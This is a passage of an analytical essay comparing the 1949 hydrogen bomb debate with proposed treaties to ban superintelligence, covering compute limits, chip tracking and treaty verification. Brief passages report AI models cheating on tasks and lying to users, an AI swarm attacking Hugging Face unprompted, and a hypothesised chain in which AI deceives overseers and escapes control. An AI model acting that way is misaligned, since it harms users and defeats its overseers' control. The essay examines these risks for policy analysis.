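The case for holding back then depends largely on what one believes about B and R. Good verification raises R, because a country that catches a cheat early can start building before it is far behind, and this lowers the chance of cooperation required to justify holding back. If a rival could use superintelligence to dominate everyone else for good, R would be terrible and the required chance would approach certainty. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, lowers the required chance by making B worse, because two countries building superintelligence are two chances of disaster. If B falls to the level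 of R or below, holding back is better however unlikely the rival is to follow, which was the majority annex's position in 1949.

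## What exactly would be given up

A government can only give up a technology that it can describe. Describing the Super in 1949 was easier than one might expect, given that nobody yet knew how to build it. The six members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC) who signed the majority annex wrote that it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the atomic bombs of the day and destroy 20 to 100 times the area.

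### A weapon defined by its yield

The two ranges fit together by the cube-root rule for blast. According to *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a US government handbook, an explosion of W kilotons reaches a given pressure at a distance of

d = d₁ × W^(1/3).

d₁ is the distance for one kiloton, and the damaged area grows as W^(2/3). Multiplying the energy by 100 multiplies the distance by 4.6 and the area by about 22, while multiplying it by 1,000 multiplies the distance by 10 and the area by 100. These are the committee's figures, except that it rounded 22 down to 20. *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a staff paper written for Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, expresses the upper figure as a distance, saying that a hydrogen bomb might do within ten miles what the Hiroshima bomb did within one.

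By the same rule, an error in predicting a bomb's energy produces a proportionally smaller error in the area of blast damage. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account of the tests, reports that the American explosion of November 1952 released more than five times the energy its designers had predicted. That would mean about three times the expected area of blast damage. Castle Bravo in 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, which is 2.5 times the energy but less than twice the area. However, the rule covers only blast, and Bravo harmed the islanders and the Japanese fishermen through fallout.

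Many proposals to restrain AI also rely on a number, the count of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence stopped. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for smaller runs above 10^22.

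Nobody has a formula for predicting harm from FLOP like the two-thirds power law that relates a bomb's yield in kilotons to the square miles it destroys. Researchers have found fairly regular curves that relate computing power to how well a model predicts text. Predicting what the model can do is much harder, and predicting the damage is harder still, because it depends on who uses the model, what defences they meet and whether the model does as it is told. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. Their figure of 10^24 FLOP is a guess that they deliberately set low.

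A limit set in FLOP also becomes less strict over time, because better algorithms get more ability from the same amount of computation, whereas a kiloton does the same damage now as it did in 1949. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed agreements, including four whose strict limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the estimated rate, algorithmic progress would make up that 1,000-fold difference in a little over six years.

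### What the GAC kept

Herbert York stressed in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the GAC's members objected to only one application of fusion. They did not ask the country to give up powerful bombs. They wanted more fissionable material and more battlefield weapons, and they supported boosted bombs and therefore research on fusion.

Hans Bethe proposed another substitute, a very large fission bomb. The United States tested one, called King, in November 1952, although by then it was a backup for the Super rather than a replacement. King yielded 500 kilotons, about 33 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb, which gives about ten times the area of blast damage. Mike, tested the same month, had about 20 times King's yield and so 7 or 8 times its area of blast damage. Eight Kings were therefore a respectable alternative to one Mike for a country with enough uranium and bombers.

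But the permitted work overlapped with the forbidden work. The GAC recommended a new reactor project that could produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen useful in both boosted bombs and the Super. The majority could only ask the Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors to understand that the reactors were not a step towards the Super. York thought the committee's advice was sound but conceded that work on boosting would very probably have led eventually to the ideas behind very large bombs.

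The Soviet test of August 1953 shows how hard the borderline cases could be. York describes the device as tens of times as powerful as a standard atomic bomb and probably a little less powerful than King. It used a lot of fissionable material to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and he did not count it as a superbomb. If both countries had by then taken Fermi and Rabi's pledge not to develop "weapons of this category", Moscow would have kept it if the category was defined by yield. If the category included any bomb that burned fusion fuel, Moscow would have broken the pledge, and so would Washington with its boosted bombs.

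A limit on yield would still have covered most of what the GAC feared because, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy paper explained, effects of critical size hold down the yield of a fission bomb but not of a hydrogen bomb. A pledge never to test anything above one megaton would have allowed King and everything smaller but ruled out Mike and Bravo. It would also have allowed smaller hydrogen bombs. The GAC saw no chance that these could compete economically with fission weapons, but many two-stage warheads now in service yield less than King did.

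Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also want to allow much other AI development and use. Under the Scher treaty, people could go on using today's models, and developers could train new ones below the limit. A technical body could exempt work on self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even when a training run exceeds the limit. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement names only superintelligence, so read literally it would not restrict less capable AI.

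Whether this is as good a substitute as King depends on what a country wanted superintelligence for. A hospital might be content with a narrow system that reads scans, but a defence ministry probably wouldn't be if *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is right that superintelligence would be a way to "fast-track all future military innovation".

Eight fission bombs can do the work of one hydrogen bomb, but nobody knows whether many lesser AI systems could likewise do the work of a superintelligence. If a million copies of an expert-level system could, a country that banned superintelligence but kept those copies would give up very little, and it would also keep most of the danger. If they couldn't, the ban would remove the danger, but the country would give up something it had no replacement for.

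### Where to draw the line for AI

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition describes what they fear, but no inspector could test whether a model meets it. Their treaty therefore presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the treaty bans crossing a numerical limit, and the definition of superintelligence gives the reason for the ban.

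Training compute is useful as a dividing line because a developer can estimate it before the run begins, which is mainly why Scher and colleagues chose it. The first difficulty is deciding what to count. A developer trains a model on a vast body of data and then improves it with further training, and the finished model can also give better answers if it computes for longer before replying. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a dispute over whether a limit should cover only the initial training or the later computing as well. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. Neither of their limits covers the extra computing a finished model does before replying, because that isn't training.

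Better algorithms also undermine a compute limit, sometimes abruptly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 in one step. Their treaty therefore also restricts research and lets large training runs use only techniques from an approved list. The GAC's proposal was less strict. Its members opposed an all-out effort to build the Super but wanted work on boosting to go ahead, even though it might teach people how to build one.

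The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP per training run is also below the state of the art. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both models were trained before anyone proposed the limit. The Joint Committee's staff suggested in 1950 that it may be easier "never to do what is still undone" than to undo what has been done. A ban on superintelligence could have this advantage, but a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP has largely lost it, because developers would have to stop doing something they already do.

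A limit on measured capability would aim more directly at what people fear. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one, and Amodei's second essay on pacing also favours capability thresholds. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do until someone has trained it, so the test comes after the training it was meant to prevent. The GAC faced a version of this problem, and wanted the government to explain that nobody could explore the Super without building and exploding one. But a company still has its model after testing it, unlike a bomb, which the test destroys. A test can also miss abilities that the testers didn't think to look for.

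Automated AI research is a third possible dividing line. If Aschenbrenner is right, this is how superintelligence would come about. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any system can automate AI research, and Amodei's proposed waiting period between models depends on the same line. The line is weak because automation comes gradually. A program can finish a researcher's line of code, write the whole experiment, run it, or decide which experiment to run next. In 2025, some large technology companies already claimed that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. A rule against any use of AI in AI research would therefore ban ordinary programming tools, while a rule against "mostly" automated research would require someone to measure the share. The skill is also hard to remove from a general model, because a model that writes good software can write software for training models.

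These lines work better together. A crude limit on compute can stop the largest runs while inspectors test smaller models and a technical body grants exceptions. Someone then has to keep adjusting the limit as algorithms improve. Under the Scher treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limit immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the United States and China would each have a veto. The United Nations plan for controlling atomic energy was similarly flexible, since an international agency would have decided which materials counted as dangerous. Such discretion is probably unavoidable for AI, but it means that a country accepting the limit also gives up whatever the technical body later decides to include, whereas a country renouncing the Super would have known roughly what it was giving up.

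### Civilian uses

The GAC wanted the government to tell the public that the Super had no known or foreseeable use outside war. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy paper drew the same contrast between the materials. Uranium-235 and plutonium had immense potential value as reactor fuel, while deuterium and tritium had little or none outside the laboratory. There was some overlap even here. Certain peaceful reactors, including one in Canada and one in France, used heavy water, which contains deuterium, so a ban on producing deuterium in quantity would have interfered with them. A ban on the bomb itself would have cost civilians nothing. (American engineers later spent years on plans to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, and gave them up.)

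General AI systems have uses almost everywhere. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention finance, healthcare and defence, and they expect AI to contribute to medical breakthroughs and to automate much of the economy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would have drawbacks, including the loss of beneficial AI abilities, the end of the American lead, and losses to industry and financial markets.

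A ban on superintelligence could hold back these uses of AI, because the same progress that might lead to superintelligence would also improve the systems behind them. A defender of the ban can fairly answer that most of these uses belong to AI that already exists, and that nobody has yet benefited from superintelligence, but a low limit would still give up some improvements for the sake of safety. A high limit would give up less, though a developer might then reach superintelligence without crossing it. Companies that earn money from models near the limit will have a reason to argue for a high one. No one has found a gap in AI like the one between fission bombs and hydrogen bombs, which would have let a government choose a safe limit while giving up almost nothing of civilian value.

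### A promise that rests partly on doubt

In 1949 the leading idea for the Super was to use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium until it burned, with tritium to help it ignite. Physicists could not show by calculation that this would work. Making tritium also reduced plutonium production, since each tritium atom took a neutron that a reactor could have used to make a plutonium atom, which weighs about 80 times as much. Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1950, later testified that the country might have given up between 20 and 80 plutonium bombs for the effort, then found after two or three years that the Super didn't work.

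The majority annex draws on these doubts when it says it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop the weapon. Yet the main report, which all eight members at the meeting endorsed, gives a better than even chance of success within five years. Critics later accused Oppenheimer and his colleagues of giving too pessimistic a forecast in order to support their moral objections. York replied that the forecast could hardly have been more favourable given what people knew in 1949.

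The forecast was also right, although the design being considered at the time was wrong. The United States tested Mike three years after the GAC met. Teller and Ulam had found the successful design in 1951, during the final calculations for George, a test meant only to show that a fusion reaction could be made to run under ideal conditions. The GAC had written of an "imaginative and concerted" effort, and success did require a new design.

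At his security clearance hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer explained how this had affected him. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg 2002), an edition of the transcript, dates his best-known remark to 13 April: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. Later in the hearing he called the 1951 programme technically sweet too. In this testimony he doubted whether the GAC's report would have had the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951.

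Oppenheimer had reasons to put it that way. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him, and technical doubts were safer to admit to than moral ones. He also told the hearing that the world would be somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided the weapon, so he had not abandoned the hope behind the report. Even so, his testimony is hard to reconcile with the majority annex, which bases its recommendation on dangers to mankind that "wholly outweigh" any military advantage. A bomb that works is more dangerous than one that doesn't, so a better design should have strengthened this argument. If it weakened Oppenheimer's opposition instead, that opposition probably depended more on doubts about feasibility than the annex suggests.

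Someone who doubts that a technology will ever work gives up little by promising not to build it, and may abandon the promise if a single good idea removes the doubt. People who oppose a crash programme for superintelligence because they think current methods will never get there are in this position. They may be right, and they are useful allies of a ban while they remain sceptical. But they haven't said that they would give up superintelligence if someone showed them how to build it.

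The research restrictions in the Scher treaty are partly meant to stop anyone from finding that good idea. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research. That is a small number to monitor, but it took only two people to find the design for the hydrogen bomb, and they were at a laboratory working on a closely related problem. Scher and colleagues also worry that a different approach to AI might need so much less computation that their limits would not apply to it.

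The signatories of the 2025 statement have a different doubt, about whether anyone could control superintelligence. Their case would be stronger if superintelligence looked more feasible. A technical success in controlling it would change their minds, as it should. But Oppenheimer's remark applies here too, because an elegant method of control could tempt researchers to go ahead before anyone had shown that it worked on systems more capable than the researchers themselves.

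### Fears that nobody can calculate

Physicists could find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work by building one, but nobody would want to find out that way whether superintelligence would kill everyone. This is why the old fear of igniting the atmosphere keeps coming up. In a column on the subject in Diario Las Américas, Mookie Tenembaum thinks that Bethe could answer Teller because Teller's fear had a mechanism. One could ask which nuclei would fuse, at what temperature, and whether the reaction would gain more energy than it lost.

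Tenembaum contrasts this with the fear of AI, which he describes as a chain of hypotheses: the machine becomes more capable, then more autonomous, deceives its overseers, gathers resources, escapes control and causes a catastrophe. He writes that every link is open to argument and none comes with a number. When a safety researcher puts the risk above 10 per cent, that is an informed opinion, not a measurement. He predicts that no laboratory will ever publish a reproducible calculation of the risk of extermination, because there is nothing to calculate.

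Tenembaum is right about the percentages, but a risk doesn't get smaller because nobody can calculate it. Bethe's calculations didn't change the chance that the air would burn, only what the physicists knew about it. By Tenembaum's own account, none of them would have agreed to test the bomb before they had answered the question. If Bethe had said that the problem was too complicated to solve, it would have been strange to reply that they could go ahead. Even the 1946 report, which found that no temperature was high enough to ignite the air, left open a remote possibility of some other kind of burning and recommended further study.

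A risk isn't larger because nobody can calculate it. People can imagine endless disasters that nobody can rule out, and a government can't give up a technology for each one. Someone who wants it to give up superintelligence has to offer evidence for at least some of the steps that would lead to disaster. Scher and colleagues point to models that cheat on their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it, and the swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without being asked. These cases are evidence about deception and control, but much less so about the later steps, and nobody knows how to combine the probabilities of all the steps into an overall risk.

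Tenembaum expects the real harm to come from something like the lithium error at Castle Bravo, where nobody thought to check a minor assumption. He considers this a more sensible worry than extermination, which in his view would require a machine with a will of its own. But he accepts that a machine without desires can do harm while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, which is close to what many people who fear a loss of control have in mind. His accident differs from theirs mostly in size. The Bravo bomb released 2.5 times the expected energy, but it could release no more than its fuel contained. No one knows of a similar limit on the harm that a mistaken assumption about a superintelligence could do.

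## Whether a secret programme would be noticed

Fermi and Rabi's annex to the General Advisory Committee's report devotes one sentence to the risk that Moscow would sign their proposed pledge and secretly break it. They wrote that even "without control machinery", available physical means would very probably reveal another country's work once it led to a test. This method needed no Soviet permission because it didn't rely on inspectors.

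They had a recent example in the first Soviet atomic test. Moscow had kept it secret, but American aircraft had detected the debris over the Pacific, and Truman had announced the explosion five weeks earlier.

### How the Air Force caught the first Soviet test

The system for detecting Soviet nuclear tests was new. According to Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Lewis Strauss asked James Forrestal in April 1947 whether anyone was watching for a Soviet test, and the answer was no. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that in December 1947 a panel under Oppenheimer had "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques and instruments existed or could exist. In the spring of 1948, American tests at Eniwetok atoll gave researchers real fallout to practise on, and they found that filter papers mounted on aircraft collected it well.

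The method relies on the mixture of radioactive isotopes produced when the nuclei in a bomb split, which hardly occurs in nature. A test in the open air lifts this mixture high into the atmosphere as fine dust, and the wind carries dust from a Soviet test east. By 1949 the US Air Force's weather planes were regularly crossing the dust's likely path between Japan and Alaska.

On 3 September a filter that a plane had carried at 18,000 feet for three hours gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. The threshold for an alert was 50, according to Northrup and Rock's 1966 account in the CIA's classified journal. Until the beginning of August the threshold had been 100, which this filter would not have reached, though a second filter from the same plane gave 153.

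This was the system's 112th alert. The previous 111 had turned out to be earthquakes, volcanoes or ordinary changes in background radiation, so the staff wanted more evidence than one reading. They measured the radioactivity of the same filter paper repeatedly and found that it faded as fresh fission products do. They also sent up more planes, which made 92 special flights between 3 and 16 September and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

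Chemists then worked out when the explosion had happened. Fission produces isotopes in known proportions, and each isotope decays at its own rate, so the proportions change with time in a predictable way. If one isotope has a half-life of T₁ and another a longer half-life of T₂, the ratio of the first to the second halves every

T = 1 ÷ (1/T₁ − 1/T₂).

Cerium-141 has a half-life of about 32.5 days and cerium-144 one of about 285 days, so the ratio of the first to the second halves roughly every 37 days. If the ratio has fallen to three quarters of its starting value, a chemist knows that the fission happened about 15 days earlier. In 1948 the Navy's chemists separated these two isotopes from old rainwater in Virgin Islands cisterns and found them in the proportions expected from that spring's American tests.

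Burr (2009), introducing declassified documents on the first Soviet atomic test for the National Security Archive, reports that the Air Force dated the explosion to between 27 and 30 August 1949 and concluded that it was a plutonium bomb. The true date was 29 August. The Navy separately analysed rainwater and found that the fission had probably happened no earlier than 24 August. Scientists at Los Alamos and in Britain made their own checks. Meteorologists traced the winds back to Asia, but at first nobody could find the explosion in acoustic or seismic records. Analysts later noticed weak signals at two acoustic stations, which gave them the site.

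On 9 September the CIA's director could tell Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. A panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer then reviewed the evidence and agreed that a bomb had caused it. Officials were discussing whether to wait a few days for more chemistry when they learned by telephone that a rumour had reached the news wires, and Truman announced the news at once. It had taken five days to catch the first debris and 25 to tell the public. Meanwhile, on 16 September, a Defense Department board had ordered an end to spending on the programme, and its chairman had to reverse the order.

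Fermi and Rabi's confidence was therefore reasonable, though Soviet leaders hadn't tried to hide the debris because they didn't know that the Americans were looking for it. Governments later moved their tests underground, where most of the debris stays, but seismometers around the world would detect an underground explosion as large as the Super's. The Navy was still collecting rainwater when the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953.

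### What the filters could not catch

The same system had given no warning that a test was coming. Three days before Truman's announcement, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, almost four years after the actual test. The detection staff had a similar estimate on a chart in their office, which made them slow to believe their instruments.

By then the Soviet Union had built a whole industry, including the reactor near Chelyabinsk that made the bomb's plutonium, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes. American intelligence had picked up some signs. Burr mentions secretly acquired information about a process in Soviet-occupied Germany for making purified calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal, but the analysts responsible for the estimate did not take it into account. So the United States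 missed the programme partly because it was hidden and partly because nobody put the available evidence together.

A programme to design the Super would have been even harder to detect, since for a long time it consisted of people doing calculations. Fermi and Rabi's sentence refers only to work that has reached "an advanced stage". Tests were so useful to an observer because the designers couldn't do without them, and the General Advisory Committee thought that finding a workable design might take many tests.

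Other countries could therefore police a pledge not to test a hydrogen bomb, but not a pledge not to develop one. Under either pledge, a dishonest government could do all the theory and engineering in secret and be discovered only when it tested the bomb. The Americans took more than a year and a half to get from the Teller–Ulam design to the Mike test, and a rival could have worked for that long before anyone noticed. But the Mike device was far too big for an aircraft to carry, so a first test, though a late warning, would probably have come before the cheat had a usable weapon.

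### The nearest thing in AI to a test

The closest counterpart in AI to a bomb test is a large training run. It is expensive, and developers can't replace it with theory, but it emits nothing like a test's fission products. Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear analogy cite several differences, including that AI is digital and hard to detect.

Detection also has to come earlier than it did for the hydrogen bomb. A country that had tested a bomb still had to turn it into a weapon and manufacture it, but a developer that has finished a training run can copy the model and run as many copies as its chips allow. The developer may use the model only internally, so outsiders cannot count on a public release to reveal it. Someone has to notice the training run while it is going on, or the preparations for it.

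Those preparations do leave physical traces in chips, buildings and electricity use, and the traces grow with the size of the training run. As a rough example, suppose a run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 manages in practice. The run then needs 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days, so finishing in 100 days takes about 145,000 chips. If each chip accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 200 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average.

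Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years the same result takes a ninth of the computation.

| Training run | FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large run | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 200 megawatts |
| Same result two years later | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 23 megawatts |
| Limit in the Scher treaty | 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

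A site that draws 200 megawatts is hard to disguise, but plenty of ordinary factories use 23, and 290 chips would fit in a corner of an office building. Newer chips do more work each, so a secret programme would need fewer of them than the table shows. The improvement in algorithms is also an assumption, and it would slow down if a treaty stopped the research. But any improvement would make a secret programme harder to detect, whereas the signal from a hydrogen bomb test did not shrink each year.

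### Keeping track of the chips

Current proposals start with chips because they are scarce and specialised, whereas electricity is used for everything and algorithms take up almost no space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this might work. It is a working paper for the research organisation RAND, published without peer review. It covers activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and assumes that owners must declare their chips and what they use them for.

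An inspector must establish four things: that the declared computing is what the owner says it is, that it obeys the rules, that the declared data centres are not doing anything else, and that there are no undeclared ones. A sensible cheat will evade whichever check is weakest, so excellent monitoring of known data centres is of little use if nobody is looking for unknown ones.

To find undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues would follow chips from the factory to their destruction, checking the location and owner of a random sample. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a check of n chips finds at least one gap with probability

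1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a government secretly moved 16,000 chips from a register of a million, checking only 300 chips on the register would expose this more than 99 per cent of the time. If it moved just 290, the same check would have about an 8 per cent chance of success, and reaching 95 per cent would take more than 10,000 checks. These figures assume that an owner can't borrow a chip for the day of the inspection. Baker and his co-authors suggest identification marks that are hard to fake, perhaps backed by cameras.

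Random checks of a register cannot detect chips that were never on it. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, after half a million the year before. The 145,000 chips in the example are 7 to 10 per cent of the 2024 figure, and 16,000 are about 1 per cent. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on tracking down existing chips, and reject the argument that new ones will soon make them unimportant. The danger of a hidden cluster depends on how many chips it contains, whatever their share of the world's total. Scher and colleagues also think that voluntary registration would fail because Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was holding some chips back.

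Their treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, they would take about five years to reach the treaty's strict limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to pass 10^22 FLOP, above which a developer needs inspectors' approval. If algorithms went on improving, two years later the same 16 chips could match the result of a 10^24 run in about 200 days. The exemption would then have to shrink every year, and the ban would before long cover computers that ordinary people own.

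### Checking what a known data centre is doing

An inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its chips are doing. One way to check is to rerun part of the work. The developer hands over the code, the data and saved intermediate versions of the model. The inspector picks a stretch of training at random, repeats it on trusted chips, and sees whether the result nearly matches the next saved version. Researchers already know some ways to fake these records, and no one has yet designed tests that catch every fake.

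Re-running the declared work also can't reveal undeclared work. To detect it, Baker and colleagues suggest metering the chips' power use. If a data centre uses more electricity than its declared work needs, or that work runs unusually slowly, the chips may be doing something else as well. Inspectors could also fit devices that sample the data passing between chips, but the most thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign equipment, and encryption would defeat them unless the owner shared the key.

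Another approach is to have each chip keep a signed record of its own work. This would give the clearest view of what chips were doing, but only if nobody could tamper with them, which has been hard to ensure so far. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Designers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

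Metering is less ambitious, but it leaves a margin of error. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of what a 145,000-chip data centre does, the remaining 1 per cent would be equivalent to 1,450 chips, which could do five times as much computation in 100 days as the Scher treaty allows in one run. A defender of the treaty can reply that the limit is so low for this reason. The hidden run would use about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B, and that model did not endanger the world. A low limit leaves room for mistakes, though better algorithms would gradually reduce it.

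### Satellites, inspectors and informers

Baker and colleagues rate satellite images as only a supplement in the search for secret data centres, although Cold War experience suggests looking for secret sites from above. Infrared images can show where a large building gives off heat, and inspectors can then visit it. But a government could put the data centre underground, under water, or inside what looks like another kind of plant. It could also generate its own electricity, so a search of utility records might miss the data centre.

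On-site inspection works better at declared sites. Inspectors can check a data centre for hidden rooms during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, and leave sealed cameras behind. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. They also propose short-notice inspections of suspicious places, though inspectors need some reason to suspect a place before they can ask to see it.

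The reason to suspect a secret programme may well come from a person. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. The formula for missing chips gives a crude idea of the odds. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent. With 30 people it would be 26 per cent. Real colleagues' decisions are not independent, because the same loyalty or fear may keep them all quiet. Fewer people could also need to know as AI systems take over more of the research.

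In the 1940s, secrets leaked mostly from the United States to the Soviet Union. Spies in the Manhattan Project saved the Soviet Union a year or two, by Burr's account, while American analysts misjudged the date of the Soviet bomb by years. American officials might reasonably worry that whistleblowers would expose an American violation much more reliably than a Chinese one. To protect whistleblowers from a hostile government, Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings in person between inspectors and employees, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They also propose interviews, in which employees might unintentionally reveal a violation. Both measures depend on the suspected government agreeing to let inspectors in, which it might not do.

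Ordinary espionage needs no such agreement. It might also catch attempts to defeat the technical checks, since somebody has to alter the chips or falsify the records. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies would add witnesses, but they would be little use in finding a site that a government had hidden from the company's own staff.

Some alarms would be false, as 111 were before September 1949. The Air Force could find out whether an alarm was real by sending up more planes, because the evidence was drifting over the open ocean. An outsider who notices an unexplained building in another country drawing 23 megawatts may be able to find out why only by asking the owner. Baker and his co-authors propose escalating in stages, starting with a request for an explanation, then a closer inspection, a demand to pause the data centre, and partial penalties. These steps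 take time, and the run in the example lasts only 100 days.

### How a cheat might still succeed

Much of the sceptics' case appears in the proposals themselves. Scher and colleagues say their treaty could fail because of secret state projects or countries outside the agreement, and admit that they can't predict how well its safeguards would work. They think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them once they realise what superintelligence would mean for their power. They therefore argue for acting early, because inspection would be easier now than after several more years of chip production.

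A government might also avoid needing a large facility by spreading a training run over many small ones. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this decentralised training is increasingly successful and makes inspections less useful. They answer that chips scattered over fifty buildings are still missing from the register, and that so many sites need more staff, any of whom might talk. This seems right as long as the run needs specialised chips. If thousands of consumer machines could do the job, counting AI chips would no longer help, and inspectors would have to rely on human sources.

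Algorithm research is the hardest thing to police, as theory and design were for the Super. It needs relatively few people and little equipment, and a successful idea can fit in a short document. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect forbidden research. They would also have inspectors look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized runs that the treaty still allows, since someone must have researched those methods. These inspections would catch only careless cheats, because a careful one would save the new method for the forbidden run.

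Because chips and algorithms keep improving, Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent a given capability forever. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can prepare defences before those abilities spread. If they are right, monitoring could support a slowdown of some years much better than a permanent ban.

Even perfect detection might not give enough warning. A government that openly withdrew from the Scher treaty would still have the chips in its monitored data centres, and could start a large training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues accept this so that people can go on using existing AI. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but everyone would lose the benefits of AI in the meantime.

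Hardly any of the technical equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the checks that use chips, meters and data taps until researchers make substantial progress. Much of the work had barely begun when they wrote. They list about $4 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware. The Air Force's detection office initially asked for $30 million in 1940s money and received $6 million.

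The Air Force detected a Soviet atomic test less than two years after Oppenheimer's panel had doubted that this could be done, so the current shortcomings of AI verification are weak evidence that it will never work. But the physicists had an easier task, because they were looking for a substance that every fission bomb produces and that the Soviets had not tried to hide. They had also practised on American explosions. Governments could practise AI verification too, by hiding a cluster of chips on their own territory and sending a team to find it.

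## Who profits and who can decide

A government gains little from detecting a rival's secret programme if it can't stop the same work at home. In 1949 the American government could easily stop domestic work on the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had given the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ownership of all fissionable material and the plants that made it. Companies and universities took part only as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, but neither could have built a hydrogen bomb independently or found another customer for one. An all-out programme needed the president's approval, so Truman could have prevented it by doing nothing.

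### The lobbies of 1949

Truman still came under pressure. On 14 October 1949, two weeks before the General Advisory Committee (GAC) met, the Air Force's chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, told McMahon's congressional committee that the military wanted faster work on the Super. The Air Force was quarrelling with the Navy that month over money for long-range bombers, and the Super would need such bombers to carry it.

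The laboratories also stood to gain, because they grow by winning projects. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez wanted their laboratory at Berkeley to build reactors that could make tritium for the hydrogen bomb, and Alvarez expected to direct the project. In 1952 Lawrence and Teller got a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, with the Air Force's support. None of the three men stood to earn a dividend from the bomb.

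Truman later told his assistant press secretary that $300 million in spending had settled the hydrogen bomb decision in the autumn of 1949. He was probably thinking of the large expansion of uranium and plutonium plants he had approved that October. Fission bombs also needed those materials, so the money would not have been wasted if he had refused to build the hydrogen bomb. Refusing would have meant a fight with the armed services and much of Congress, but his decision would have held because nobody who disagreed with him could build the bomb elsewhere.

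### What AI companies earn and what they owe

Several private companies are building advanced AI at their own expense and selling it to anyone who will pay. According to Mint, the government understood exactly the science and technology involved when it ran the bomb project.

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when the company filed a prospectus for its initial public offering. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports quarterly growth of 145 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third. At those rates, third-quarter revenue would be about $16.8 billion, more than in the first half of the year.

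Anthropic also reported a half-year loss of $80.7 billion, though its loss from operations was $693 million. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) explains that most of the larger figure is an accounting effect. The company had issued bonds that convert into shares, and the bonds rose in value along with the company.

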